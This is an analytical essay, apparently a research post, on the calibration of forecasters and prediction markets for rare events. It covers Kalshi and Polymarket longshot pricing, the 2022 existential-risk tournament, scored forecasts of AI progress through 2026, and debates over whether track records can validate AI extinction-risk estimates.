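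Markets supply far more low probabilities. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, examined 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using prices from the last ten days before each market closed. A third of the prices were 10 cents or less, and people who paid less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money on average, after fees. If buyers of 5-cent contracts lose 60%, the events happen only about 2% of the time. This overpricing shows some signs of shrinking.

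In *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, the blogger jonbecker analyzed 72.1 million Kalshi trades and found smaller losses than Bürgi and colleagues did. Contracts priced at 5 cents paid out 4.18% of the time, so buyers lost about 16% before fees. Buyers of "yes" at 1 cent lost 41%. Percentage losses seem to grow as the price approaches zero. This probably explains some of the gap between the two studies, because Bürgi and colleagues' average includes the very cheapest contracts.

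On Polymarket, even the direction of the error depends on the counting method. In *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026) used 588 million trades to calculate what buyers of contracts priced below 10 cents would have earned by holding them until the market resolved.

| What counts equally | Return below 10 cents |
|---|---|
| Every dollar spent | −19.3% |
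| Every contract | −6.3% |
| Every event, with its related contracts grouped together | +4.1% |

A single event, such as a presidential election, may have dozens of contracts, one for each possible winner, and nearly all must lose. Treating them as separate tests repeats the mistake of treating fifty states as fifty tests. The return per dollar is also very uncertain, with a 95% range from −47% to +8% despite covering 100 million purchases, because much of the money went into a few events. In all three calculations, the average gap between price and outcome was only about a quarter of a percentage point, which is small for most purposes but large for anyone trying to tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.5% one.

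### Political events and routine ones

No large study separates wars and pandemics from everything else. The closest comparison is between politics and more routine subjects such as sport. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and estimated how far prices in each subject should move away from 50%. As with Intrade's prices, the correction raises the odds to a power *b*.

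The table applies Le's estimates for Kalshi, from two days to a week before a market closes, to a price of 10 cents. The last column is approximate because it leaves out a second, smaller correction for whether "yes" wins too often overall.

| Subject | *b* | What a 10-cent price means |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.83 | 1.8% |
| Weather | 1.20 | 6.7% |
| Cryptocurrency prices | 1.12 | 7.9% |
| Finance | 1.07 | 8.7% |
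| Sport | 1.04 | 9.2% |

Political events priced as unlikely therefore happened much less often than their prices implied. The pattern also holds on Polymarket, where Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that buyers of political long shots lost 46 cents per dollar. They found that buyers of sports long shots gained 18 cents per dollar, but the range (−75% to +111%) is so wide that the true result could easily be a large loss. Le's data include no prices below 5 cents, so they can't show whether the error continues at 1 cent.

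The probability a price implies also depends on when it is quoted. In the last hour before a weather market closes, *b* falls to 0.69, so a price of 10 cents then implies a probability of about 18%. *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) found that Kalshi's sports prices were well calibrated in the middle of a contract's life but not near its end.

Moshrefi also studied parlays, which combine routine events into a rare one by paying only if several games all go the bettor's way. Parlays cost more than the product of the separate games' prices, and the gap grew with the number of games. Because this happened even when the separate games were priced accurately, Moshrefi attributes the gap to a markup on the parlay itself. Some of the overpricing of other rare events may likewise reflect a seller's markup rather than a mistaken belief about their chances.

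Political contracts are an imperfect guide to catastrophes because they are mostly about elections and government decisions. But politics is the most dramatic subject with a large record, and in that record low probabilities were usually too high. Someone looking only at famous surprises would have concluded that they were too low.

### How many questions it takes

Suppose a critic suspects that events a platform gives 3% really happen 10% of the time. Every such event that happens favours the critic by 3.3 to 1 (0.10 ÷ 0.03), and every one that doesn't favours the platform by 1.08 to 1 (0.97 ÷ 0.90). If the critic is right, the average gain per question, in logarithms, is

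0.10 × ln(0.10 ÷ 0.03) + 0.90 × ln(0.90 ÷ 0.97) ≈ 0.053

To reach evidence of 20 to 1, the critic needs a total of ln(20), or about 3.0, which takes about 57 questions. If the critic is right, around six of those events should happen, instead of the two implied by the platform's forecasts. The same calculation works for other errors.

| Probability given | True frequency | Questions for expected evidence of 20 to 1 |
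|---|---|---|
| 3% | 10% | 57 |
| 10% | 3% | 82 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 213 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 445 |

Exaggerated risks take longer to detect than understated ones, but only by a factor of about two.

The questions must be independent. By the formula used earlier for battleground states, 57 questions with a correlation of just 0.1 provide less information than nine independent ones, and no number of them provides more than ten would. A forum comment by Dubrawski quotes a 2020 count by Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of Metaculus, who found that 54% of its yes-or-no questions had resolved "yes" since 1 March, and 62% of those about the pandemic, compared with about 30% historically. Part of the jump may come from deadlines, because a question about whether something will happen by December can resolve "yes" in April but usually can't resolve "no" until December. Even so, the pandemic evidently changed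 the answers to many questions at once.

### The hundred million forecasts

Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that nobody could detect a forecaster who exaggerates tiny risks. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, but one always reports it and the other never reports less than 1%. The two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that each must answer about a hundred million questions under the log score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the honest forecaster to have a 95% chance of a better average score.

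The reasoning is correct for the case they describe. The 1% floor matters on only one question in a hundred, where it worsens the rival's log score by an average of 0.0025. Averaged over all the questions, her disadvantage is 0.000025, while luck typically moves the score on a single question by about 0.5. Their estimate leaves out some constants, and including them raises it to about two billion.

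But the number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, because the same surprises hurt both their scores equally.

| Set-up, under the log score | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| Different questions, all probabilities | about 2 billion |
| Same questions, all probabilities | about 110,000 |
| Same questions, only those with a true chance below 1% | about 1,100 |

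An evaluator can get close to the last row by looking only at questions on which the rival answered 1%.

The exaggeration in the thought experiment is also mild. True probabilities spread evenly below 1% average 0.5%, so the rival's forecast is typically only about double the true probability. Narayanan and Kapoor's motivating example is far more extreme, with one forecaster saying 1% and another saying one in a million. If the second is right about events of this kind, almost certainly none of 300 will happen. If 1% is right, the chance that none happens is only about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so 300 independent questions without a single event would give evidence of about 20 to 1 in favor of the second forecaster.

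The Kalshi studies found that "yes" contracts priced at 1 cent paid out only about 0.6% of the time, so Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong that exaggerated small risks are undetectable in principle. They are right that a good average score on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks. Such exaggeration may still be undetectable in practice among human forecasters, because IARPA left out questions about very unlikely events, Metaculus' nuclear panel could go below 1% on only one of its eight questions, and few people have forecast hundreds of unrelated events with chances that small.

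### Questions nobody asked

Metaculus opened its first question on coronavirus infections on 19 January 2020, weeks after the first patients fell ill in Wuhan, so there is no crowd forecast from December 2019 to score. Pooling more questions doesn't fix this, because a platform can be perfectly calibrated on all its questions even if it has none about the most important event of the year.

Question writers tend to follow the news. The platforms' questions on Ukraine came after the Washington Post had reported Russia's plans, and Good Judgment Open's two questions on Afghanistan opened a month before Kabul fell. The record therefore contains many dangers people already feared, including some that never materialised, and few that nobody had thought of. This probably makes forecasters look more alert than they were.

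Broad standing questions would help, such as whether the World Health Organization will declare an international health emergency in a given year. It did so in four of the twelve years from 2008 to 2019, so Laplace's rule would have given about a 36% chance of a declaration in 2020. A forecaster could have made that estimate in December 2019 without knowing about the outbreak in Wuhan. But a much smaller outbreak could also have led to a declaration, so a hospital could not have used the estimate to plan for a pandemic.

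*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, discusses how to choose forecasting questions fairly. The textbook answer is to take a random sample of all the questions that matter, but nobody knows how to define that set. The paper suggests that people who disagree about forecasters' abilities take turns choosing questions, so that their biases offset each other. That would make the sample fairer, though neither side could ask about an event it hadn't imagined.

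Someone unconnected with the platforms could at least measure the gap by listing the ten most important events at the end of each year and counting how many had an open question six months earlier. Selecting events by outcome is appropriate here because the aim is to measure attention, not calibration.

### Forecasts over 25 years

Most platform questions resolve within a year or so, but Tetlock and colleagues were able to score some forecasts after 25 years. They asked 13 people in 1988 and 34 in 1997, including specialists and other well-educated people, which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also asked which countries' borders would change. The table compares the forecasters' average Brier scores with those of a benchmark that gives every country the same probability, equal to the rate at which the event actually occurred. Nobody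 could have known that rate in advance.

| Subject | Years ahead | Benchmark | Specialists | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons | 10 | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Nuclear weapons | 25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Borders | 5 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders | 10 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders | 25 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Forecasts about both borders and nuclear weapons were less accurate over longer periods, but part of the decline doesn't reflect lower skill. Borders changed in 10% of cases within five years and 23% within 25, and it is harder to score well on events whose probability is closer to 50%. Measuring skill against the benchmark allows for this. On borders, skill fell from about a third at five years to an eighth at 25, and specialists had no advantage. On nuclear weapons, specialists' skill was still about a half at 25 years.

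When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of acquiring nuclear weapons, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for other forecasters. Across both groups, 25-year forecasts were 6 percentage points too high on nuclear weapons and 3 points too low on border changes, so forecasters did not consistently exaggerate change.

The evidence is thin, however. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers, so the specialists' success rests largely on three countries. Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters some chance of success, and people spent about a minute on each country. The scale had steps of ten percentage points, so someone who thought the chance was 4% had to answer 0% or 10%. About 65% of all answers were 0%.

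In 1997 the same people estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. Specialists on nuclear proliferation gave an average of 11% for the next 25 years, and the others gave 18%. Nobody used one, so the specialists have the better score. If a nuclear war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse, with an average Brier score over the 10-year and 25-year forecasts of 0.85, compared with 0.73 for the others.

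The specialists' 25-year and 100-year forecasts were also more consistent with each other. If the risk stays constant, an 11% chance in 25 years becomes 37% in a century (1 − 0.89⁴), close to the 40% they gave. By the same calculation, the others' 18% becomes 55%, but they gave 42%. The two groups' forecasts for the century are almost identical, and nobody can score them until 2097 unless someone uses a nuclear weapon before then.

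## Forecasts of AI progress since 2022

Tetlock and colleagues waited 25 years to score their forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders, but forecasts about AI from 2022 already have outcomes. Some of the people who made them also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Their AI forecasts are the closest available test of people who make such estimates, although they test only expectations about AI's capabilities, and an extinction estimate also depends on other things.

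### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, where Philip Tetlock is chief scientist, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on dangers such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, though the institute later gave the numbers as 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The participants went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. They could earn rewards for accurate forecasts and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. A correct forecast of extinction could never be rewarded, so the incentives were probably stronger on short-range questions.

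The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts.

### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group assigned to four AI results. Three were scores on standard tests for language models, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. The last column shows the experts' probability divided by the superforecasters'.

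| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio in the experts' favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | – |

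The experts did better on all four, but they were surprised too, since they gave none of these results even a 50% chance.

Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, the opposite of their mistake about AI. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the superforecasters had forecast $4.50 and the experts $3.50. In both AI and climate, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made the AI experts more accurate and the climate experts less accurate. The AI results may therefore partly reflect experts' optimism about their own field, which happened to be closer to the truth.

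Over all 38 questions, the groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which is well within the range expected by chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse.

Two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the individual forecasters. They succeeded partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

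The institute also checked whether the more accurate forecasters gave higher or lower estimates of long-term risk, but every correlation was close to zero and none was statistically significant.

This is a weak test, because a person's score on 38 questions, only a few of them about AI, is a noisy measure of skill. Suppose better forecasters do give lower risk estimates, and true skill has a correlation of −0.3 with those estimates and 0.4 with scores on these questions. The expected correlation between scores and risk estimates is then only −0.12 (−0.3 × 0.4). With 169 people, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.08 in either direction, so the tournament would probably have missed the relationship.

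### A survey that was about right

An earlier contest had a similar result. From 2021 to 2023, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of scores on AI tests, including MATH. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), forecasters from the prediction market Hypermind underestimated progress the most. Their forecasts were still too low in the second year, while those of machine learning researchers had improved. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated.

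People who follow AI closely did better in a survey about AI progress in 2025. AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that 421 people answered it between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. The outcomes below come from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Starting point | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
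| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

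The respondents were almost exactly right on two tests, too high on one and too low on two. They badly underestimated revenue, partly because the starting figure they were shown was several months old. Those who answered late had an advantage on mathematics, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which was much of the year's gain.

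Half of these respondents expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw a more than 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People in the survey who expected such machines before 2030 were about as accurate over a short period as those who expected them later, so, as in the tournament, short-term accuracy did not show whose long-term view was better.

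Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. The scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described AI taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario.

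### The panel and Todd's scoring

The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public since mid-2025. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared many of the panel's forecasts with what had happened by October 2026. Todd is on the panel and also scored his own forecasts. The coding row includes figures from the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

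| Question | Forecasts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, higher than most of the panel | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score (hard programming problems), end of 2026 | Median expert 14%, Todd 23% | At least 33% by early 2026 |
| Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, end of 2025 | Most of the panel about 4% | 5.7% |

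Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, that AI experts did somewhat better, and that company leaders were slightly too optimistic. He adds that most forecasters rightly expected AI to have little effect on employment or economic growth so far.

The coding result is less solid than it looks as a percentage, because it is based on only 15 problems, of which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that earlier models had solved only one each, but three different problems between them, so the improvement was partly in reliability. Todd puts the best score at the end of 2025 even higher, at 53%.

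In August 2025, Todd forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% for the end of 2026. About eight months earlier, the AI Digest respondents had correctly forecast 40% for the end of 2025. Todd's forecast was too low even though he had more recent information and was more optimistic than most of the panel. He says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, and often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one.

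The largest surprise was in mathematics research. A survey in December 2024 asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an important open problem, such as one of the $1 million Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, according to Todd. The LEAP panel was more optimistic when it answered a similar question between 18 August and 15 September 2025 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025). Its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), and a 20% chance by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026 and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. If the chance was the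 same every day, 20% by the end of 2030 implies only about 4% in the first year. Todd had given a 7% chance by December 2027.

### Timelines in 2026

By spring 2026, superforecasters no longer seemed to expect slower AI progress than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June, reports when each group expected most of the panel to agree that artificial general intelligence exists. It defines this as a system that outperforms nine in ten professionals at almost all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. Both groups gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100. Assuming they do, the median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

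These dates are often quoted without the condition. For an expert who gives the condition an 80% chance, the overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). The experts' conditional forecasts were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, so their overall median was closer to 2057.

The panel also forecast results from METR, a group that measures the length of software tasks AI can complete with an 80% success rate. Length is the time a skilled human would need for the task. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and the median superforecaster forecast 3.5. METR reported a model at 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

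The figure would have to double about every seven months to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.5 by the end of December. That is roughly the long-run rate METR had reported in early 2025, before it was clear that the faster recent trend would last. Todd's forecast of six hours implies doubling about every four months, if he started from the same figure. In October, he thought his forecast was on track.

### Have the slow forecasts simply resolved first?

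As with Metaculus' pandemic questions, a question resolves early if the event happens early and otherwise stays open. If AI had not won gold by 2025, the Olympiad question would still have been open, and the institute would have had no success or failure to report. Scoring only resolved questions therefore favours people who expected fast progress.

*Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) shows the effect in 2,018 Metaculus questions. When the data were collected, only 35 had resolved before their scheduled date, but including these visibly changed how well calibrated the forecasts looked.

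Todd's October scoring has this problem too. A forecast that a test score would reach 32% by December is too low once the score is 94%, but one that is too high can't be shown wrong until December. Todd thinks his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026 may turn out too high. But the bias can't explain everything, because the tournament's three questions about language-model tests concerned scores at set dates, and on those alone the superforecasters still averaged 12% and the experts 30%.

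### Slow generalists or one linked surprise?

One reading of this record is that generalists rely too much on past rates of change. This usually works, as the success of the two simple rules suggests, but it fails when change speeds up. The superforecasters' low probabilities in 2022 and the time-horizon forecasts of 2026 both fit this reading. The 2026 forecasts are harder to excuse, because by then everyone on the panel could see how much forecasters had underestimated AI progress since 2022.

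But the experts' time-horizon forecast was nearly the same, so this weakness is not limited to generalists. On one question, superforecasters expected faster progress than any other group on the panel. Asked in spring 2026 when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the median superforecaster said 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. AI has also quickly become better at forecasting. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the institute could no longer find a statistically significant gap between AI and skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten Metaculus professionals scored higher than the ten best AI forecasters, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

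The other reading is that a few linked questions about one fast-moving field provide little evidence of anyone's skill. If the four results in the tournament had been independent, the ratios in the table would multiply to 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But better language models raised all the scores at once, much as one polling error affected many states in 2016. With a correlation of 0.5, the formula used for battleground states counts four questions as 1.6 independent ones, and the ratio falls to about 5 to 1. If the four were a single surprise, it is about 3 to 1.

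Forecasters also do not underestimate technology in general. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a Tel Aviv University study of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. The forecasts were too high on technology and military conflict and too low on elections, according to *Tel Aviv University study* (Blizovsky, 2026). A forecaster who expected faster change everywhere because of AI's progress would have done worse on hydrogen and carbon capture.

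Most forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's capabilities, and in 2022 superforecasters did so more than AI experts. That is moderate evidence that the experts understood AI better, but it comes from too few independent questions to show that superforecasters are generally bad at forecasting rapid change. Another of the tournament's questions, which could add to this evidence, asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by 9 to 1, whereas if he does not, it will favour the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1.

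### From capability to extinction

The fact that forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities does not by itself show whether their extinction estimates are too low or too high. An extinction estimate is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause extinction, multiplied by the chance that it then does so. Suppose Mara puts the first at 50% by 2100 and the second at 0.8%. Her estimate is then 0.4%, close to the superforecasters' median. If recent progress convinces her that AI is certain to become that powerful by 2100, her estimate rises to 0.8%. To reach the AI experts' 3%, she would also have to nearly quadruple the second number, and scores on mathematics and coding tests are little evidence for that change.

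Faster progress could raise or lower the second number. It might leave too little time to develop safeguards, or AI might become good enough at research to help develop them. Her total could even fall if she cut her estimate of the second number by more than half.

The AI experts also underestimated capabilities, so anyone who thinks this mistake makes the superforecasters' 0.38% too low should think the experts' 3% is too low for the same reason.

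## How the record is cited in the dispute over AI risk estimates

AI systems' test scores provide little evidence about the chance of extinction, so people who argue over AI risk estimates often appeal to forecasters' records on other subjects. If defenders of the estimates quote only the successes, readers will trust the estimates too much. Readers can check for selective quotation by reading what each side wrote and looking up what it left out.

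### The same forecast as a success and a failure

In a June 2020 article in Time, Law counted the superforecasters' early February forecast of 100,000 to 200,000 COVID-19 cases by 20 March as a success. On 20 February, the superforecasters gave a 3% chance to the correct answer, which was more than 200,000 cases, and the Winton Centre treated this as a lesson in overconfidence.

Law did say that the count reached 200,000 one day before the deadline, so a careful reader could work out that the forecast range was wrong. But Law left out the 3%, which Slate Star Codex had publicised two months earlier. Law also credited the panel with forecasting the approval of Brexit in 2020, without mentioning that it had given Leave a 23% chance in 2016. The article's opening example was a superforecaster who doubted Anthony Fauci's statement that there was a good chance of a vaccine by the end of 2020,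 and expected one in mid-2021. Britain and the United States both authorised a vaccine in December 2020.

The Winton Centre did not mention the early February range or that the count passed 200,000 only a day before the deadline. It also did not compare the superforecasters with anyone else, so readers could not tell whether 3% was worse than the estimates of experts or other crowds. Its post called 3% "about as low as you'd go without claiming certainty", but a forecast of 0.1% would have been far more wrong.

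Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Post-COVID Reopening* (2022) still cites the phrase "eerily accurate predictions" from Law's Time article as a credential, although the company knew by then how both the case count and the vaccine had turned out.

Axios' *The superforecasting guide to accurately predicting the coronavirus* (2020) cited two correct past forecasts, on baseball's return and Disney World's reopening. It also included three forecasts that were still open, which are better evidence because nobody could have picked them for their outcomes. These were a 79% chance that Joe Biden would win, a 69% chance that the Democrats would control both houses of Congress, and a 58% chance that US regulators would approve no COVID-19 drug before 31 July 2021. The first two happened, but the third did not if the question counted remdesivir, which regulators approved in October 2020. In that case,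 the average Brier score is 0.16, better than the 0.25 from forecasting 50% each time, but it covers only three questions.

### Why a good record may not carry over to AI

The argument about track records in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* has six steps.

1. A forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic with past cases, with a theory, or with her own record of accuracy.
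2. For an asteroid strike there are both past cases and a theory, because thousands of small impacts and some physics allow an estimate for large ones. For extinction by AI there is neither.
3. That leaves the forecaster's record. Records have been "invaluable" for geopolitical events.
4. But a record is evidence only about similar events. If someone who is excellent at calling elections announced that aliens would land within a year, nobody should believe it.
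5. A good average score also doesn't rule out that a forecaster greatly exaggerates very small risks.
6. Forecasts of extinction take too long to score, and if extinction happens nobody will be left to score them.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that no forecasting record can show which AI risk estimate to trust, and that governments should not restrict AI development based on such estimates. They add that a government limiting people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a probability alone doesn't provide one.

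The critics concede a good deal in the third step and more later. They accept that forecasting AI milestones is worthwhile, and that success at it is evidence of future success at the same task. The fifth step is right about average scores on ordinary questions, though enough questions about rare events would expose a large exaggeration. In the sixth step, the critics mention reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting one another's forecasts instead of the outcome. It has worked about as well as ordinary scoring in some tests, but they doubt that it helps when nobody has much evidence.

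The fourth step matters most, but the alien example makes it look stronger than it is. We reject the alien forecast mainly because we have overwhelming reason to think a landing unlikely, and there is no such agreement about AI. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of AI experts' estimates of the probability of extinction by 2100 ranged from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity between events is a matter of degree, so forecasters' record in geopolitics could still be weak evidence about their AI forecasts.

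Weak evidence would not change an estimate much, however. Suppose Nora gives equal weight to the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%, so her estimate is 1.7%. If she decides that the superforecasters' record makes their number twice as likely to be right as the experts', her estimate falls to 1.3%, a small change compared with the gap between the two groups.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction. This is itself a forecast about an unprecedented event, with no number, reference class or track record to support it. A reader raised nearly the same objection in the comments.

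### Two defences of the numbers

Molly Hickman's reply, *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, appeared in August 2024. Hickman disclosed working for Metaculus and having previously worked for the Forecasting Research Institute. Hickman argues that numbers are clearer than words such as "negligible" and are useful even without a good reference class. Hickman also argues that forecasters' success on short-range AI questions can show who understands AI better, and thinks policymakers should care less about the exact chance of extinction than about which earlier events would be warning signs.

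One of Hickman's examples contains a mistake. In it, a person puts the chance of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a serious AI-enabled cyberattack at 1%, and would raise her extinction estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These estimates are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies an extinction risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times her starting estimate. Readers can find the mistake only because the example uses numbers, which supports Hickman's case for using them.

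The reply leaves most of the argument about records unanswered. It doesn't discuss exaggerated small risks, and it offers no evidence that accuracy over months extends to forecasts for 2100. Hickman says only that *if* Metaculus is consistently right about AI progress, its users probably understand the subject well.

Scott Alexander's 2024 Astral Codex Ten essay, *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, is mainly about whether a probability means anything for an event that happens once. He argues that if Samotsvety, a team of highly successful forecasters, puts the chance of a president's impeachment at 17%, an oil trader who relies on that number will do better in the long run than one who guesses. He also argues that a probability isn't supposed to measure how much one knows, since a fair coin and a coin with an unknown bias both have a 50% chance of landing heads.

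Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander that such probabilities are legitimate in principle, and Alexander grants that probabilities about AI are "more lightly held" than those about politics. They disagree about what to do with a lightly held probability. Alexander thinks people should still state it, because otherwise they would express the same opinion more vaguely. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government should not act on it.

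Alexander goes too far when he compares citing the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's estimate of a 20% chance of catastrophe with citing climatologists' belief in global warming. Climatologists' opinion carries weight largely because they agree with one another, but AI experts disagree about the risk, and one puts it at 0.25%.

### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters began with a Washington Post column in November 2013, in which David Ignatius reported that the top forecasters in IARPA's tournament had done about 30% better than the average intelligence analyst with access to secret data. His source was a participant in the tournament. The study that people usually cite for the claim came later, when Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and his colleagues compared the Good Judgment Project with a prediction market inside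 the intelligence agencies on 139 questions from 2013 and 2014. Fewer than a fifth of those questions had closed when Ignatius wrote his column.

The claim changed as people repeated it. A 2017 paper by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who had worked on the project, attributed the result to superforecasters. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, still gives a version of the claim in a summary of Good Judgment's track-record page.

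| Source | Who did better | Than whom | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignatius, 2013 | The top forecasters | The average analyst with secret data | About 30% |
| Goldstein and colleagues | The project's best way of pooling its volunteers | The agencies' prediction market | 34.7% |
| Mellers and colleagues, 2017 | Superforecasters | US intelligence analysts | About 30% |
| Slate Star Codex, 2020 | Tetlock's "prediction infrastructure" | Top CIA analysts | – |
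| Longterm Wiki | Superforecasters | CIA analysts with classified information | About 30% |

In March 2022 the research consultancy Arb corrected the claim, pointing out that it compared a sophisticated method of pooling the project volunteers' forecasts with a thinly traded market of analysts. When the volunteers traded in a market of their own, they did about as well as the analysts, and the plain average of their forecasts was notably less accurate than the analysts' market. Goldstein's team also picked the winning method from about twenty after seeing the results, though several others were nearly as accurate.

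Arb's first version still mistakenly called the winners superforecasters. A reader objected that the pool contained thousands of ordinary volunteers and only a few dozen superforecasters. Arb changed the text, and Good Judgment later confirmed that the study had no superforecaster-only pool. Another reader, who had co-written a paper on forecasting for the government, questioned whether the losers were really experts, since an analyst who specialises in the Horn of Africa might have been trading on the price of the rouble.

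Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment, replied that the company had added to the confusion with "imprecise language on our website". They accepted that nobody has compared superforecasters directly with the analysts, but offered an indirect comparison. In the tournament's fourth year, superforecasters trading in their own market did about as well as the pooling method that had beaten the analysts the year before.

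This argument is stronger than it first appears because it compares one market with another, which partly answers Arb's objection about pooling. But the questions came from different years, and the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two methods were equally good. Superforecasters would probably have beaten the analysts' market, by an unknown margin.

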